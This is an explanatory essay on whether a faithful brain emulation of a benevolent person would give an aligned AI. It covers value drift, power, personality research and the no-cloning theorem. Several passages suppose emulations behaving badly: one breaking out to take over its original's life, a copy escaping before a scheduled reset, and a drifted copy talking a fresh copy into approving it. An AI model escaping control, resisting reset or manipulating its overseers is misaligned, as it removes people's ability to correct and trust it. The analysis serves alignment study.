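# Can a human mind be copied faithfully, and what would a faithful copy require?

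## The copying machine and the argument built on it

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology in which engineers would record a particular brain in great detail, build a computer model from the recording, and run the model so that it behaves as the original brain would. Nobody has done this for a human or a mouse. People have wanted it for medicine, for studying the brain and as a way to outlive the body. In recent years it has also come up in work on AI alignment, the attempt to build machines whose aims agree with those of the people who live with them. Some writers on alignment argue that a machine able to copy a benevolent person would produce a second agent with that person's values, without anyone having to write the values down. Others reply that nobody can build such a machine, so the argument shows little.

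A person's values, as the term is used here, are what they care about, as shown by how they would choose across many situations, including ones they have never met. Many people hand in a lost wallet when a shop assistant is watching, but whether they value honesty depends on what they would do in an empty street, with a year's wages in the wallet, or in a situation too strange for anyone to have a rule about it.

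### The argument in premises

Suppose a laboratory owns a machine that makes a perfect physical copy of whatever its staff put inside. The argument then goes:

1. At least one benevolent person exists, someone who would treat others well even with far more power than people normally have.
2. That person's physical make-up fixes their values. Nobody could differ from them in values without also differing from them physically.
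3. The machine makes a copy with the same physical make-up.
4. So the copy has the same values, including in situations in which nobody has tested either of them.

The attractive conclusion at the end of step 4 follows quite simply. If *s* is the person's complete physical state at the moment of copying, and *e* is everything that reaches them from outside afterwards, then *s* and *e* together determine the probability P(*a* | *s*, *e*) of each action *a*. The copy also starts in *s*, so its probabilities match the person's for every *e*, including those in which nobody has ever seen the person. By contrast, engineers train a machine-learning system on a finite number of cases and then have to hope that it has learned the rule they had in mind.

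The formula implies only that the original and the copy would respond in the same way to the same events, and they will experience different events from the first minute. It also requires *s* to be exactly the same in both. If the copy is merely close to the original, step 4 follows only if small differences in make-up produce small differences in values, which is a claim about brains that someone would have to check.

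Philosophers call the dependence in premise 2 supervenience. Someone who thinks a non-physical soul makes our choices will reject the premise, but most people who work on the brain assume something like it.

Premise 1 gets less attention than it deserves. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, assume that an emulation inherits the personality and value system of the person scanned, then ask whom to scan first. They want a volunteer between 21 and 65 who has long been content with life, whose motives include the welfare of all people, and who cares rather little for power. They would bar the project's researchers and their families, who might feel pressure to volunteer. They liken the choice to deciding what sort of god to have. The encyclopedia-style entry *Whole brain emulation* raises a similar worry that the values of whichever emulations people copied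 most could come to dominate society.

Choosing a good person is surely easier than defining goodness. Parents choose babysitters without a theory of kindness. But they can check references from past babysitting jobs, whereas nobody has a track record with superhuman power. The evidence for premise 1 comes from ordinary life, but the argument requires the premise to hold far outside it.

### Why it appeals to people who work on alignment

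People usually give a machine an aim by stating it, but nobody has managed to state human values in full. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist quoted in Quanta Magazine, thinks a highly competent machine and people with "an imperfect ability to specify human preferences completely and correctly" are enough to cause a catastrophe.

Part of the difficulty is that human values have a particular history. *Human Values Are Contingent*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, traces friendship to our ancestors' need for allies in a tribe and romantic love to their mating patterns. A person can guess whether a joke will amuse others by noticing whether it amuses them. An AI can't use that method because, unlike a copied person, it doesn't start with a brain that works like ours. At a 2024 workshop in Berkeley on neurotechnology and AI safety, Maria Avramidou of the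 University of Oxford argued, as supporters of copying hope, that a successful emulation should have the values of a biological human, so nobody would need to specify its initial values (Rao, 2024, *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*).

Copying also offers an answer to people who think human values are too complicated for any machine. In an exchange under the post *I consider alignment impossible (yes, literally and completely)*, one side called our values infinitely complex, and the other pointed out that there are finitely many people, each with finitely many neurons. The first side's better point was that people keep changing what they want, so any fixed list of values goes out of date. This is much less of a problem for a copy than for a list, because a copy would include whatever in the person causes those changes.

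*Constitutional AI Alignment* offers a more awkward rival to copying. It argues that a large language model, trained on trillions of words of human writing, already has a detailed grasp of human morality, so its builders would need only a short verbal instruction pointing to the part of that knowledge they want it to follow. If this is right, the problem that copying solves has mostly gone away. But a system can know a great deal about kindness and not act on it, as a skilled fraudster does. A copied person would act on the values as well as know about them, so a narrower case for copying remains.

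### An existence proof and a plan

People use the argument for two purposes, and much of the disagreement about it comes from running them together.

One purpose of the argument is to give an existence proof, which shows that a thing can exist by describing one example, whether or not anyone can build it. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth (2025) argues that one could scan a person's brain and run the emulation faster than the brain runs to get a more capable agent closely aligned with a less capable one. Roko's *A nonconstructive existence proof* has a similar aim. Roko says in the comments that until he wrote it, aligned superintelligence might have been logically impossible for all anyone knew.

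Premises 1 to 4 show only that a duplicate would be as capable as the original, because a flesh-and-blood copy has the same kind of brain and thinks at the same speed. Getting a more capable agent requires either many duplicates or a faster one. A thousand duplicates of a good researcher would get more done than she could alone, if they cooperated. A faster duplicate would have to run on a computer instead of living tissue, so the proof would need a further premise, that the values survive the move.

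The other, practical purpose is to copy a trustworthy person and run the copy fast or in quantity to do work too dangerous to leave to an AI that nobody understands. This takes more than the possibility of copying. Someone has to build the machine in time and at an affordable price, and then have good reason to trust the copies it produces.

The standard objection is that a machine able to duplicate anything is impossible in practice. If true, this defeats any plan that relies on such a machine, but it doesn't refute the existence proof. That proof requires only that a second brain in the same arrangement be possible, however it came about, and we know the arrangement is possible because one already exists. Even if a law of physics ruled out perfect copying devices, two brains could still match by a wildly unlikely coincidence.

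The objection does make the proof less useful. London has more inhabitants than anyone has hairs on their head, so at least two Londoners must have exactly the same number of hairs. This reasoning is valid, but it doesn't help us find them. Likewise, the copying argument only requires people who think alignment is impossible in principle to change their minds. Someone who thinks alignment is possible but very hard can accept the whole argument without changing their plans.

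Wyeth suspects that his example is essentially the only one. He thinks it's very hard in practice to build a smarter agent aligned with a given person unless the agent contains an explicit or disguised emulation of that person. In his view, an AI that learned someone's preferences by watching them would need an increasingly detailed model of them, which would eventually amount to a copy. If he is right, a proof that copying is impossible would be bad news for alignment in general. But his evidence is thin, consisting largely of the lack of other convincing proposals so far. He also concedes that thoroughly selfless people may be a counterexample, since they could share aims without being copies of one another.

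The objection also overstates what the plan requires. The plan needs a record of one brain at the level of detail on which that person's values depend, not a machine that can duplicate any object. A printer can reproduce a novel exactly without copying the fibres in the manuscript's paper. Whether a person's values depend on details as fine as those fibres is a question about brains, and general doubts about copying machines don't settle it.

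Even the lesser machine has well-informed critics. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) puts the earliest expert date for a human emulation in the mid-2040s, probably well after AI matches people at most work. It estimates that each emulation would need between 10,000 and 40,000 high-end AI chips and run at up to about five times human speed. The scan would kill the person, and a slightly wrong model might produce someone "effectively drunk or insane". The figures are rough, and many were worked out with the help of an AI model, but they would have to be far off for emulations to be cheap. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* adds that partial emulations must come before whole ones, and that AI developers could use what they learn from the partial ones to build dangerous systems before whole emulations exist.

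Others are more hopeful about the science. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) predicts that computers will reproduce the brain function of a small animal within several years, and that human emulation will follow perhaps within our lifetime. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* is sympathetic to the project but calls human emulation a monumental task. All of this matters for the plan, but someone who wants only the existence proof can ignore the numbers.

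### Three kinds of copy

"Copying a person" can mean at least three different procedures. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described versions of all of them in *Dualism Through Reductionism* (1986).

A **duplicate** is a physical copy of a person, with the same kinds of matter in the same arrangement. Purely as a thought experiment, Moravec described making one with a matter transmitter, which identifies a body's atoms or molecules one at a time and sends the list to a receiver, where a second machine assembles the person from a local supply. Premise 3 describes a duplicate, so the argument needs no changes to cover duplicates.

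An **emulation** is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's behaviour by reproducing its internal causes at some level of detail. Moravec imagines a robot surgeon that examines a clump of about 100 neurons, writes a program that models the clump, and connects the program to the surrounding tissue. The patient, fully awake, holds a button that switches between the neurons and the program. If pressing it makes no difference, the surgeon removes the neurons and moves to the next clump, until no brain is left. Moravec also mentions a single scan of the whole brain as an alternative for squeamish patients.

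An emulation shares none of the original's matter, so the argument carries over only if values depend on the brain's organisation at the level the engineers recorded. The physicist Adrian Kent points out in *Replication Ethics* (2019) that we don't yet know whether a description in terms of neurons and synapses is enough to explain how a human brain functions.

A **behavioural copy** is a model fitted to what a person says and does, without a brain scan. Moravec imagines a computer worn like spectacles, which watches its owner for most of a lifetime and learns to anticipate every move, until it can fool the owner's friends on the telephone. His computer also monitors brainwaves, so it doesn't quite fit the definition. Feygin and colleagues draw a related distinction between emulation, which copies the causes of behaviour, and simulation, which copies only the outward result.

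The original argument fails for behavioural copies because premise 3 is false. The model and the person needn't share any internal cause. Its defenders replace that premise with a different assumption. *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI* starts from an AI that imitates people without detectable error, and calls an AI aligned if it leads to the same spread of outcomes as continued human government would. If the imitation is perfect in every situation, the conclusion follows almost automatically. But real imitators learn from a sample of behaviour, which can't provide the assurance about untested situations that made copying attractive.

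### Some neuroscience

A neuron is a cell that handles electrical signals. It collects input through branches called dendrites, and when the combined input is strong enough it fires, sending a brief pulse down a fibre called the axon towards other cells. The axon usually meets the receiving cell at a synapse, a junction with a tiny gap. The pulse stops there, and the end of the axon releases a chemical that crosses the gap and makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire, depending on the type of synapse.

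Synaptic strength is how strongly one neuron affects another through a given synapse. Experience changes it over periods ranging from a fraction of a second to hours, and these changes are a large part of learning. Over days and weeks, the brain also grows new synapses and loses old ones.

Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin, are chemicals that alter the responses of many neurons at once. The same wiring can therefore respond differently in a calm person and a frightened one.

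A connectome is a map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which, and through how many synapses. According to the 2026 memo, a human brain has 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, or roughly 2,000 synapses per neuron. At about 100 bits per synapse, a full description would take about 2 petabytes, which a data centre can easily store.

A connectome can be stored, but it records only connections, and an emulation also needs the rules for how neurons respond and how synapses change. The memo calls finding those rules functionalization and separates it from scanning. Researchers have had the connectome of the roundworm *C. elegans* for nearly four decades and still haven't emulated the animal faithfully, which shows why the two tasks need to be separated.

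### From Moravec to the start-ups

Moravec expected superintelligent machines to overtake people in everything. He wanted people to become machines in order to keep up, not to make AI safe. He expected uploaded minds to edit themselves, merge with one another and swap memories until the idea of a separate "you" became unclear. The alignment argument uses his technology for the opposite purpose, to produce a mind that keeps its values while its powers grow.

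In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap that treated emulation as an engineering project with stages. Ten years later Feygin and colleagues discussed candidates for the first upload. In 2024 the Foresight Institute, a US non-profit, brought more than sixty researchers, founders and funders to the Berkeley workshop, including staff of the brain-mapping group E11 Bio, the brain-preservation company Nectome and the emulation company Eon Systems. Rao reports that one working group thought emulation might produce superhuman entities "aligned by default". Wyeth's essay followed in 2025.

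In March 2026 Eon's chief executive made the claim in a product announcement, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, promising that a successful human upload would be "aligned, with your values, memories, relationships, and moral intuitions" (Andregg, 2026). The research foundation Carboncopies disputes that the fly was an upload. A web page in the company's name, *Upload the Human*, goes further. It describes a digital human as "aligned by definition" and forecasts a price of $7 million per upload in the second year and $100,000 in the sixth. The page is on a preview server, not Eon's official site, so it may be a draft.

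No definition can do this. If "digital human" means a faithful copy, we can't assume that a given program is one. If it means any program built from a scan, some digital humans may be badly broken. Even a perfect copy has the values of one person, which other people may have reason to fear. Andregg also lists "editable" among an upload's attractions, but an owner who can edit a mind can also edit its values.

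### Whether the copy would be the same person

The copying argument can be assessed without settling whether the copy would be *me*, which is the first thing many people ask. Step 4 requires only that the copy choose as the original would, and a new person could do that. A woman of seventy may have quite different values from those she had at twenty and still be the same person, while two strangers can share their values. Moravec spent much of his essay on the identity question. He rejected body identity, the view that a person is a particular body and that a transmitter therefore kills its passenger, in favour of pattern identity, the view that a person is a pattern and process that can continue in other material. Kent leaves the question open. He allows that the philosopher Derek Parfit may be right that personal identity is no more than psychological continuity, but adds that science may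 yet find further facts that change our minds, as the discovery of DNA changed ideas about who a child's father is. The questions of identity and values are connected when a value refers to its owner. A copy can simply share the original's wish for a theorem to be proved, but if the original wants to prove it *herself*, the copy's version of that wish is about the copy.

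## Whether a perfect copy would keep its values in new environments

An exact copy of a person would start with that person's values, but any environment that would have corrupted the original would corrupt the copy too. The premises of the copying argument therefore don't guarantee that a kind person's copy would stay kind after its owners sped it up and gave it a great deal of power, though people who like the argument tend to read it that way.

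### A person as a function

In mathematics a function is a rule that gives one output for each set of inputs, and we can describe a person this way without assuming much about psychology. Divide time into short steps. At step *t* the person is in a physical state *s*ₜ, something reaches them from outside (*e*ₜ), and chance events happen in their nerve cells (*r*ₜ). Two rules cover the rest:

- *a*ₜ = G(*s*ₜ, *e*ₜ, *r*ₜ) gives the person's action.
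- *s*ₜ₊₁ = F(*s*ₜ, *e*ₜ, *r*ₜ) gives the state they are in a moment later.

Applying the rules repeatedly shows that every action depends only on the starting state *s*₀, the history of inputs, and chance. A perfect copy also starts in *s*₀ and obeys the same laws of nature, so F and G are the same for it. In the original's place, it would therefore be just as likely as the original to take any given action.

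Let V(*s*) stand for the values of a person in state *s*, meaning the choices they would make in each of many situations before the situation had time to change them. A perfect copy starts with the same values as the original. For the copy's values to stay constant, V(*sₜ*) would have to equal V(*s*₀) at every later step, whatever the inputs had been. Whether it does depends on F, the rule by which experience changes a person, and copying reproduces F without changing it.

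Someone could defend the stronger conclusion by defining values as the whole function from experiences to behavior, including any tendency to turn cruel after ten years of flattery. A copy's values would then never change, but neither would anyone else's. A man who was gentle at twenty and a tyrant at sixty would have had a tyrant's values all along, because he was always going to respond to palace life that way. This definition makes the argument valid but not useful to people who want a safe machine, because they could know that its values will never change and still not know how it will treat them next year.

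Surroundings can also make someone behave badly without changing what they care about. A nurse at the end of a double shift may snap at a patient and be ashamed of it after a night's sleep. Whether the nurse's values have changed affects the remedy, since rest will help a tired nurse but not one who has come to despise patients.

### One doctor in three places

Take a fifty-year-old doctor whom everyone in her town considers kind. She sits with dying patients and doesn't lose her temper with confused ones. Laboratory staff copy her and put the copy to work in three places.

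In the first case, the copy goes back to the same clinic while the original takes a long holiday. She sees the same patients, and the same receptionist tells her when she has been short with somebody. The original's thirty years of work are good evidence of how the copy will behave here.

Suppose the copy next takes charge of a country. For the first time in her life, people are afraid to contradict her. She has to choose between groups of patients she will never meet, using reports from officials who want something from her. She may govern well. If she instead jails a newspaper editor to protect public health, the original would probably have done the same in her position, and the copy is still perfect.

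Finally, they run her as a program, alone, at a thousand times normal speed. (The 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition put the likely speedup at no more than about five times, so this is a thought experiment.) When a colleague outside pauses for two seconds, she waits 33 minutes. An hour's conversation takes her six weeks. She lives through almost three years every day, and by the end of a working week she has been alone for longer than most prison sentences. No human has ever had a history of inputs like this, so nobody has direct evidence about what F does with it.

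With each move, the doctor's record therefore becomes weaker evidence of how she will behave, even though the copy is equally faithful in all three places. How much weaker depends on how much good conduct comes from the person and how much from the surroundings, which psychologists have debated for most of a century.

### How steady good conduct is

The best-known experiment supporting the view that surroundings shape behavior took place over three days in December 1970. Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to prepare a short talk and walk to another building to record it. Some were to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, the others on jobs for seminary graduates. Before they left, an assistant told some students that they were already late, others that the next assistant was ready for them, and the rest that they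 had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed twice and groaned.

| What the student had heard | Share who offered help |
|---|---|
| A few minutes to spare | 63% |
| Go right over | 45% |
| Already late | 10% |

Several students on their way to speak about the Good Samaritan stepped over the man. The topic of the talk made no statistically significant difference to whether students helped, and neither did their scores on three measures of what religion meant to them.

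The experiment had only 40 students, so these percentages represent 5 of 8, 10 of 22 and 1 of 10. Students assigned the Samaritan talk helped more often, by 53% to 29%, but in a sample this small a gap of that size could be due to chance. So the experiment is decent evidence that hurry affects whether people help, but rather weak evidence that thinking about kindness doesn't.

Darley and Batson's experiment also gives little reason to think that hurry changed anyone's values. Some of the students said afterwards that they hadn't recognized the scene as one that called for a decision. Others arrived visibly upset. Darley and Batson attributed their failure to stop to conflict rather than callousness, because the experimenter was relying on them to be somewhere. A perfect copy of one of these students would have kept the same values and still not stopped for the man.

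This is a problem for our doctor in the presidential palace, where somebody is always waiting. It is an advantage in the computer, because a mind running at a thousand times normal speed is almost never late by the outside world's clock, unless its owners set deadlines to match that speed.

Something about the people themselves must partly determine whether they help, although results like these led some philosophers to claim that the situation alone does. In *To what degree do situational influences explain spontaneous helping behaviour?* (2017), Lefevor, Fowers and colleagues combined 286 results from experiments on 46,705 people. Situations affected helping in the expected direction, but many people helped even when the experimenters had arranged things to discourage it, and many didn't help when the arrangement encouraged it.

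Psychologists had a similar argument about personality in general. In 1968 Walter Mischel reviewed studies that compared how the same people behaved in two different situations. Some were studies of moral character from the 1920s, which found that people who were honest in one situation were not especially likely to be honest in the next. He reported correlations no higher than about 0.3 to 0.4, on a scale where 0 means that behavior in the first situation doesn't help predict behavior in the second, and 1 means that people rank in exactly the same order in both. With correlations this low, the most talkative person at a party is probably not the most talkative person at a seminar. Many psychologists concluded that traits such as kindness or honesty were largely fictional.

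In *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, Fleeson argued that both camps were right. He had people rate their own behaviour several times a day for weeks. A typical person's behaviour varied more from moment to moment than average behaviour differed between people. Yet people's averages for one week correlated at about 0.9 with their averages for another, which is among the highest correlations in psychology.

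A little arithmetic shows how these can both be true. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, a 2026 paper on momentary behaviour, cites estimates that between 18% and 33% of the variation in such ratings comes from differences between people, and the rest from the same person varying. Call that share *ρ*. If the moments are otherwise unrelated, the averages of *n* moments in two different weeks should correlate at

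*nρ* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

With *ρ* at 0.25 and five ratings a day for a week, *n* is 35 and the result is 0.92. The passing influences of each moment mostly cancel out in the average, so it mainly reflects what is stable in the person.

The differences between moments cancel out only if both weeks contain roughly the same mix of situations. Fleeson studied people in their daily lives, where one week is usually much like the next. His result is good evidence that the doctor's copy would be kind in the clinic, but it is no evidence that she would be as kind on average in the palace, where she would face different situations. For that we would need the correlation between behavior in one kind of situation and behavior in another, which Mischel found to be low.

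Research on moral conduct shows the same pattern. For *Eavesdropping on character*, Bollich, Doris and colleagues had 186 people wear a recorder that picked up snippets of sound over one or two weekends, then counted acts such as expressing sympathy or gratitude. People differed in stable ways. In *People stay true to moral colors, studies find* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2016), Bollich warns anyone hoping to make a roommate more sympathetic to expect "slow and minimal success". If character is that hard to improve, it may also be fairly hard to spoil, which is encouraging for the copy. But the recordings come from ordinary weekends in people's own lives, so they don't test whether character stays stable in a new environment.

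### What power does

Research on whether power corrupts has found both good and bad effects. *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026) describes a review of more than 400 studies with nearly 270,000 participants, led by Tyler Sabey, a management researcher at Arizona State University. People who felt powerful paid more attention to rewards, felt more positive emotion and acted more freely. They were more likely to help others and speak up, but also to take risks and behave aggressively. Some of the studies link power to sexual harassment. Sabey compares power to caffeine, which strengthens "what would normally be there".

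Other reviews are also consistent with an effect that can go in either direction. *Differentiating the Effects of Power and Status on Unethical Behavior*, a 2023 meta-analysis of 132 samples, found that power, meaning control over things other people need, is associated with more unethical behaviour, while status, meaning the respect of others, is associated with less. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) analysed 106 results from experiments that briefly made people feel powerful. It found no significant overall effect on helping, though it mattered whether other people could see the help. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) looked only at behaviour that brought the actor no gain in standing, and found that power promoted it more than status did.

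If Sabey is right, an honest and gentle person should become an even more honest and gentle ruler. That would greatly strengthen the copying argument. But I would be slower to rely on this claim for someone ruling a whole country, because how people behave with a little power may not predict how they behave with much more.

The experiments give people only a little power for a short time, and nobody has tested what randomly chosen doctors would do in charge of a country. Real rulers are poor evidence too, because people who fight for power and win it differ from those who don't. If power magnifies the traits a person already has, a trace of vanity that did no harm in a clinic would grow along with the doctor's kindness, and it wouldn't appear in thirty years of good references.

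### Why kindness may depend on its conditions

Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has argued that human niceness depends on a great many particulars. He was answering people who hope that an AI will pick up kindness in training, as children seem to, because kindness pays in a world full of other agents. His case has four parts:

1. Kindness helped our ancestors to win allies, but other traits could have done that job, such as a reputation for keeping one's word.
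2. The human version is full of detail. It includes how long our patience lasts, how we guard against fakers, and how far we take on other people's aims as our own.
3. Empathy may rest on a quirk of the brain. If we model other people with the same machinery we use to model ourselves, then imagining their pain will tend to hurt.
4. A mind that notices conflicts among its own motives will try to resolve them, and small differences in how it does so can lead to very different values.

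The first three parts make copying look better than training an AI. A trained AI would have to acquire all that detail by luck, while a copied doctor would have it from the start, including the doctor's quirks. The third part is a conjecture about how brains work, but the copy would have empathy whether or not anyone understands how empathy works.

The fourth part also applies to copies. Soares points out that our wish to save a drowning child takes hold only in certain contexts, and imagines an AI that is nice only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. If the AI noticed this inconsistency, it might extend its niceness to people it can't see, or drop it altogether. Our doctor could face the same choice. She has always been kind to people she could see, but in the palace her patients are rows in a table. In the computer she has centuries to wonder why she ever cared more about the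 patient in the room than about the thousands outside it. She might conclude that she should care about them all, or that the feeling was just a quirk of biology.

Human beings reflect on their motives too, and many become kinder. Soares's own example is someone who enjoys sneering at opponents, has a slight doubt about it, and eventually gives it up. Reflection therefore need not make a mind less kind, but it can turn a small difference into a large one, especially over a thousand years.

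### Wyeth's two claims, and drift

In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth separates two claims about an emulation's alignment with its original. "Weak upload sufficiency" is the claim that a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original. "Strong upload sufficiency" is the claim that near-perfect alignment is possible, to the point where the emulation serves the desires the original had before the scan and gives no special weight to its own comfort.

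He is confident of the weak claim. He expects that even an all-powerful emulation of a psychologically normal person would protect its original if it had a comfortable virtual home and secure hardware. He allows that running it ten thousand times faster than everything else might drive it insane, but thinks any competent scheme would avoid this. He accepts the strong claim for some people but not others. He concedes that torture could probably turn almost any emulation against its original, and that one that had to work constantly for no reward might try to break out and take over the original's life.

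His support for the weak claim is mostly introspection. He says he wouldn't exploit his own emulation and doesn't think that, as an emulation, he would scheme against his original. That may well be true of him, but even if it's true of everyone, it gives little assurance to anyone but the original, because both claims are about how the emulation treats one person. Plenty of tyrants have been devoted to their families, and weak upload sufficiency would still hold if an emulation protected its original but was ruthless to everyone else.

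Wyeth also worries about drift. He expects an emulation's state of mind to move away from its original's over time unless deliberate countermeasures prevent it. The emulation would then have to keep studying the original just to know what she wants. He suspects that alignment eventually breaks down under most conditions, leaving only the weak claim or something worse.

How fast a copy's values drift depends on the kind of drift, as three simple models show. Suppose a person's values move a typical distance *d* in a year. If each year's movement is random and independent of the last, the typical distance after *n* years is *d*√*n*, so a copy that lives a thousand years in one calendar year drifts about 32 times as far as an ordinary person does in that year. If something such as loneliness pushes in the same direction every year, the copy drifts a thousand times as far. But if the movement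 is random and the person tends to return to their old self, keeping only 90% of any displacement from one year to the next, the typical distance levels off at about 2.3*d*.

Nobody knows which model fits a person over a thousand years. *How Stable, Really?* gives a little support to the hopeful model, citing findings that traits are moderately consistent over long periods and become more consistent as people age. All of that evidence comes from people who lived among other people, for about a century at most.

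A reader objected under Wyeth's post that his own values had changed over the past ten years, so a fast copy would soon diverge. Wyeth replied that we usually endorse the way our values change. The reader guessed that this reply was about 70% tautology, since we judge the change by the values it left us with. I think the reader has the stronger argument.

The fair test would be to ask the earlier self. A laboratory that had stored the doctor's original state could wake a fresh copy, show it what the old copy had become, and ask what it thought. But the old copy might have spent centuries learning how to win arguments, and it would know the fresh copy very well, so it might talk the fresh copy into approving.

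### Values with "my" in them

A copy and its original can come into conflict even if their values never drift. The doctor wants her two children to be safe. Her copy wants the same for them, so the two can work together on this. But each also wants to be the one who puts the children to bed, on as many evenings as possible. They have to divide the evenings between them, so their identical values put them in conflict.

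Philosophers call words such as "I", "my" and "here" indexical because what they refer to depends on who is using them and where. Wyeth uses the term for values that refer to their owner, such as his own wish to spend the next ten thousand years solving mathematical problems. He says it must be possible to "re-center" such values on the emulation, and he accepts that this can fail for people whose values are highly indexical.

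His strong claim faces another difficulty. To serve the original's desires, an emulation has to read "my children" as "*her* children" and "my career" as "*her* career". A faithful copy won't do this by itself, because "my" refers to whoever is doing the thinking, in the copy as in the original. An engineer could edit the copy so that "my" refers to the original, but then it would no longer be a perfect copy, and the guarantee that depended on perfection would no longer hold.

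An agreement made before the scan is probably a better solution. The doctor, not knowing which of the two she will wake up as, could decide how they will divide the evenings, the house and the job. Both would remember making the promise and be equally inclined to keep it. How long they kept it would depend on how they lived afterwards, and the one in the computer might come to feel that she had made a bad deal.

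This problem is less serious than it seems for most of what alignment requires. A kind doctor's concern for strangers, for example, has little to do with the doctor's own identity. But Wyeth observes that even altruists usually care somewhat more about themselves and those close to them, and in a national leader that preference can determine who gets government contracts.

### Choosing, resetting and housing the copies

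The obvious remedy is to choose the right person. According to the W. P. Carey School of Business, Sabey similarly advises companies to select people whose tendencies they would like to see more of, or to train them first. Feygin and colleagues would look for someone who is averse to conflict and has strong attachments to others. They would add a training period modelled on the year of instruction that NASA gave its early astronauts, partly so that the selectors could get to know the candidates and anyone with doubts could withdraw.

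We can use Mischel's correlations to estimate roughly how well this would work. Suppose the selectors find someone kinder in ordinary life than about 98% of people, which is two standard deviations above average. If kindness in ordinary life and kindness in power correlate at 0.35, and both follow the usual bell curve, we should expect this person to be 0.7 standard deviations above average in power, or kinder than about three people in four. There would be about a 23% chance that they turned out less kind than average. The true correlation may well be higher, since selectors could watch a candidate for years and Mischel's figures are based on much less observation. Still, 23% is a worrying risk for a choice that Feygin and colleagues compare to choosing a god.

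Copying would let a laboratory test how a person behaves in a new environment. It could run many copies of a presidential candidate through a simulated presidency, and because every copy would start in the same state, each run would be evidence about the next. If 300 runs passed without an abuse of power, the laboratory could be 95% confident that the true rate of abuse in that environment was below about 1%. However, a copy who guessed that the presidency was a test might behave better than usual. Each run might also be a whole life for someone, which would make running 300 of them a serious ethical decision.

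Wyeth also suggests emulating more than ten people, at least once the technology is well tested, and eventually perhaps everybody, so that if some turn out badly the rest can band together against them. This is a good reason to emulate ten different people rather than make ten copies of one. If ten people each have an independent one-in-ten chance of going wrong, the chance that six or more do so is about one in 7,000. The risks for ten copies of the doctor wouldn't be independent, because much of our doubt is about her character, and all ten would share any hidden flaw in it.

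Choosing whom to copy is politically contentious. Wyeth wants the first few batches chosen for philosophical competence, but a commenter replied that many people would object to candidates whose views were so unlike their own. Another commenter worried about otherwise decent people whose highest values include controlling how others live. A perfect copy of such a person would keep that value too.

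A second remedy is to reset the copy to its original state before it has had time to change. If each run lasts ten days of the copy's own time, its values need to stay steady for only ten days. At a thousand times normal speed, each run takes just over 14 minutes. Wyeth mentions a much shorter version, in which a person's emulation runs for twenty seconds to predict whether they will soon regret a step in their reasoning.

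Resetting deals with slow changes but not fast ones. A remark about the time was enough to change the seminary students' behavior within minutes. Resetting also erases whatever the copy has learned. Its owners could let each copy leave notes for the next, but the notes can drift even if the brain doesn't, much as an office can keep a rule after everyone has forgotten the reason for it. The doctor may also have her own views on being reset. If she thinks of the end of each run as a death, even a kind woman like her would have a strong reason to escape before her ten days are up.

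The remaining remedy is to change the copy's surroundings. It could have a comfortable home, regular rest, work it had agreed to, and people who were free to tell it when it was wrong. The evidence best supports this remedy, since everything we know about the doctor's kindness comes from a similar setting. The drawback is that the people who want to copy her mostly want to use the copy in ways the clinic doesn't allow.

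They might not have to give up much. A thousand copies working at ordinary speed for a year put in as many hours as one copy running a thousand times faster, and none of them has to live through more than a year. The copies can also talk to people outside at a normal pace. Some problems can't be divided because each step depends on the one before, and a thousand copies of one woman may be poor at spotting her mistakes. But when the work can be divided, there is much less reason to run a single fast copy in isolation.

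Somebody would still have to keep the emulations' surroundings humane. One commenter on Wyeth's post expects people to run private servers full of emulations and do whatever they like to them, unseen. He argues that citizens in a democracy keep some protection because they could rise up, while emulations on a private server couldn't. Another commenter said that a company that keeps its emulations human may lose to a competitor that redesigns minds for speed and memory without caring whether they stay human. Wyeth answers that regulation could put the competitor out of business, or that the emulations could work something out for themselves. Regulation would require governments to inspect the servers, and the emulations would need to have kept their values long enough to try.

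## What physics allows: copying a person atom by atom

So far, we have assumed a machine that can copy the doctor without explaining how it would work. Someone who calls such a machine impossible may mean that a law of physics forbids it, that the laws allow it but the equipment would cost more than anyone could ever pay, or only that the copy could not be perfect. But an imperfect copy could still be good enough, just as a road can be straight enough without being perfectly straight.

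A critic who says a person can't be copied atom by atom may mean that a law of nature forbids it or that it would be too expensive. A law of nature would stop every laboratory forever, while expense would stop only those that couldn't afford it. If the copy doesn't need to be exact, proof that an exact copy is impossible doesn't weaken the copying argument.

### The no-cloning theorem

Physics has a law against copying. *Cloning in Classical Mechanics* (Baez, 2023) describes the forbidden device as a machine that takes in one electron and releases two in the same spin state. William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek published a proof of this law in 1982, and Dennis Dieks independently did the same.

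Wootters and Zurek used photons, the particles of light. A photon with vertical polarization is in a state we can call V, and one with horizontal polarization is in a state we can call H. A photon can also be in a superposition of the two, *a*V + *b*H, where *a* and *b* are numbers whose squares add up to 1. (In general they are complex numbers, but real numbers are enough here.) A filter that separates vertically from horizontally polarized light sends such a photon down the vertical path with probability *a*² and down the horizontal path with probability *b*².

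The proof relies on quantum processes being linear, which means that what a machine does to V and to H determines what it does to every superposition of them. Suppose a machine takes in a photon and a blank, and correctly turns V into VV and H into HH.

1. By linearity, the machine turns *a*V + *b*H into *a*VV + *b*HH.
2. Two true copies would be in the state (*a*V + *b*H)(*a*V + *b*H), which multiplies out to *a*²VV + *ab*VH + *ab*HV + *b*²HH.
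3. These are the same only if *a* or *b* is zero, so the machine fails on every real superposition.

An experimenter could detect the failure with a diagonal filter. If *a* and *b* are both 1/√2, the original photon is diagonally polarized and passes the filter every time. Two true copies would do the same, but each photon that leaves the machine, tested alone, passes only half the time.

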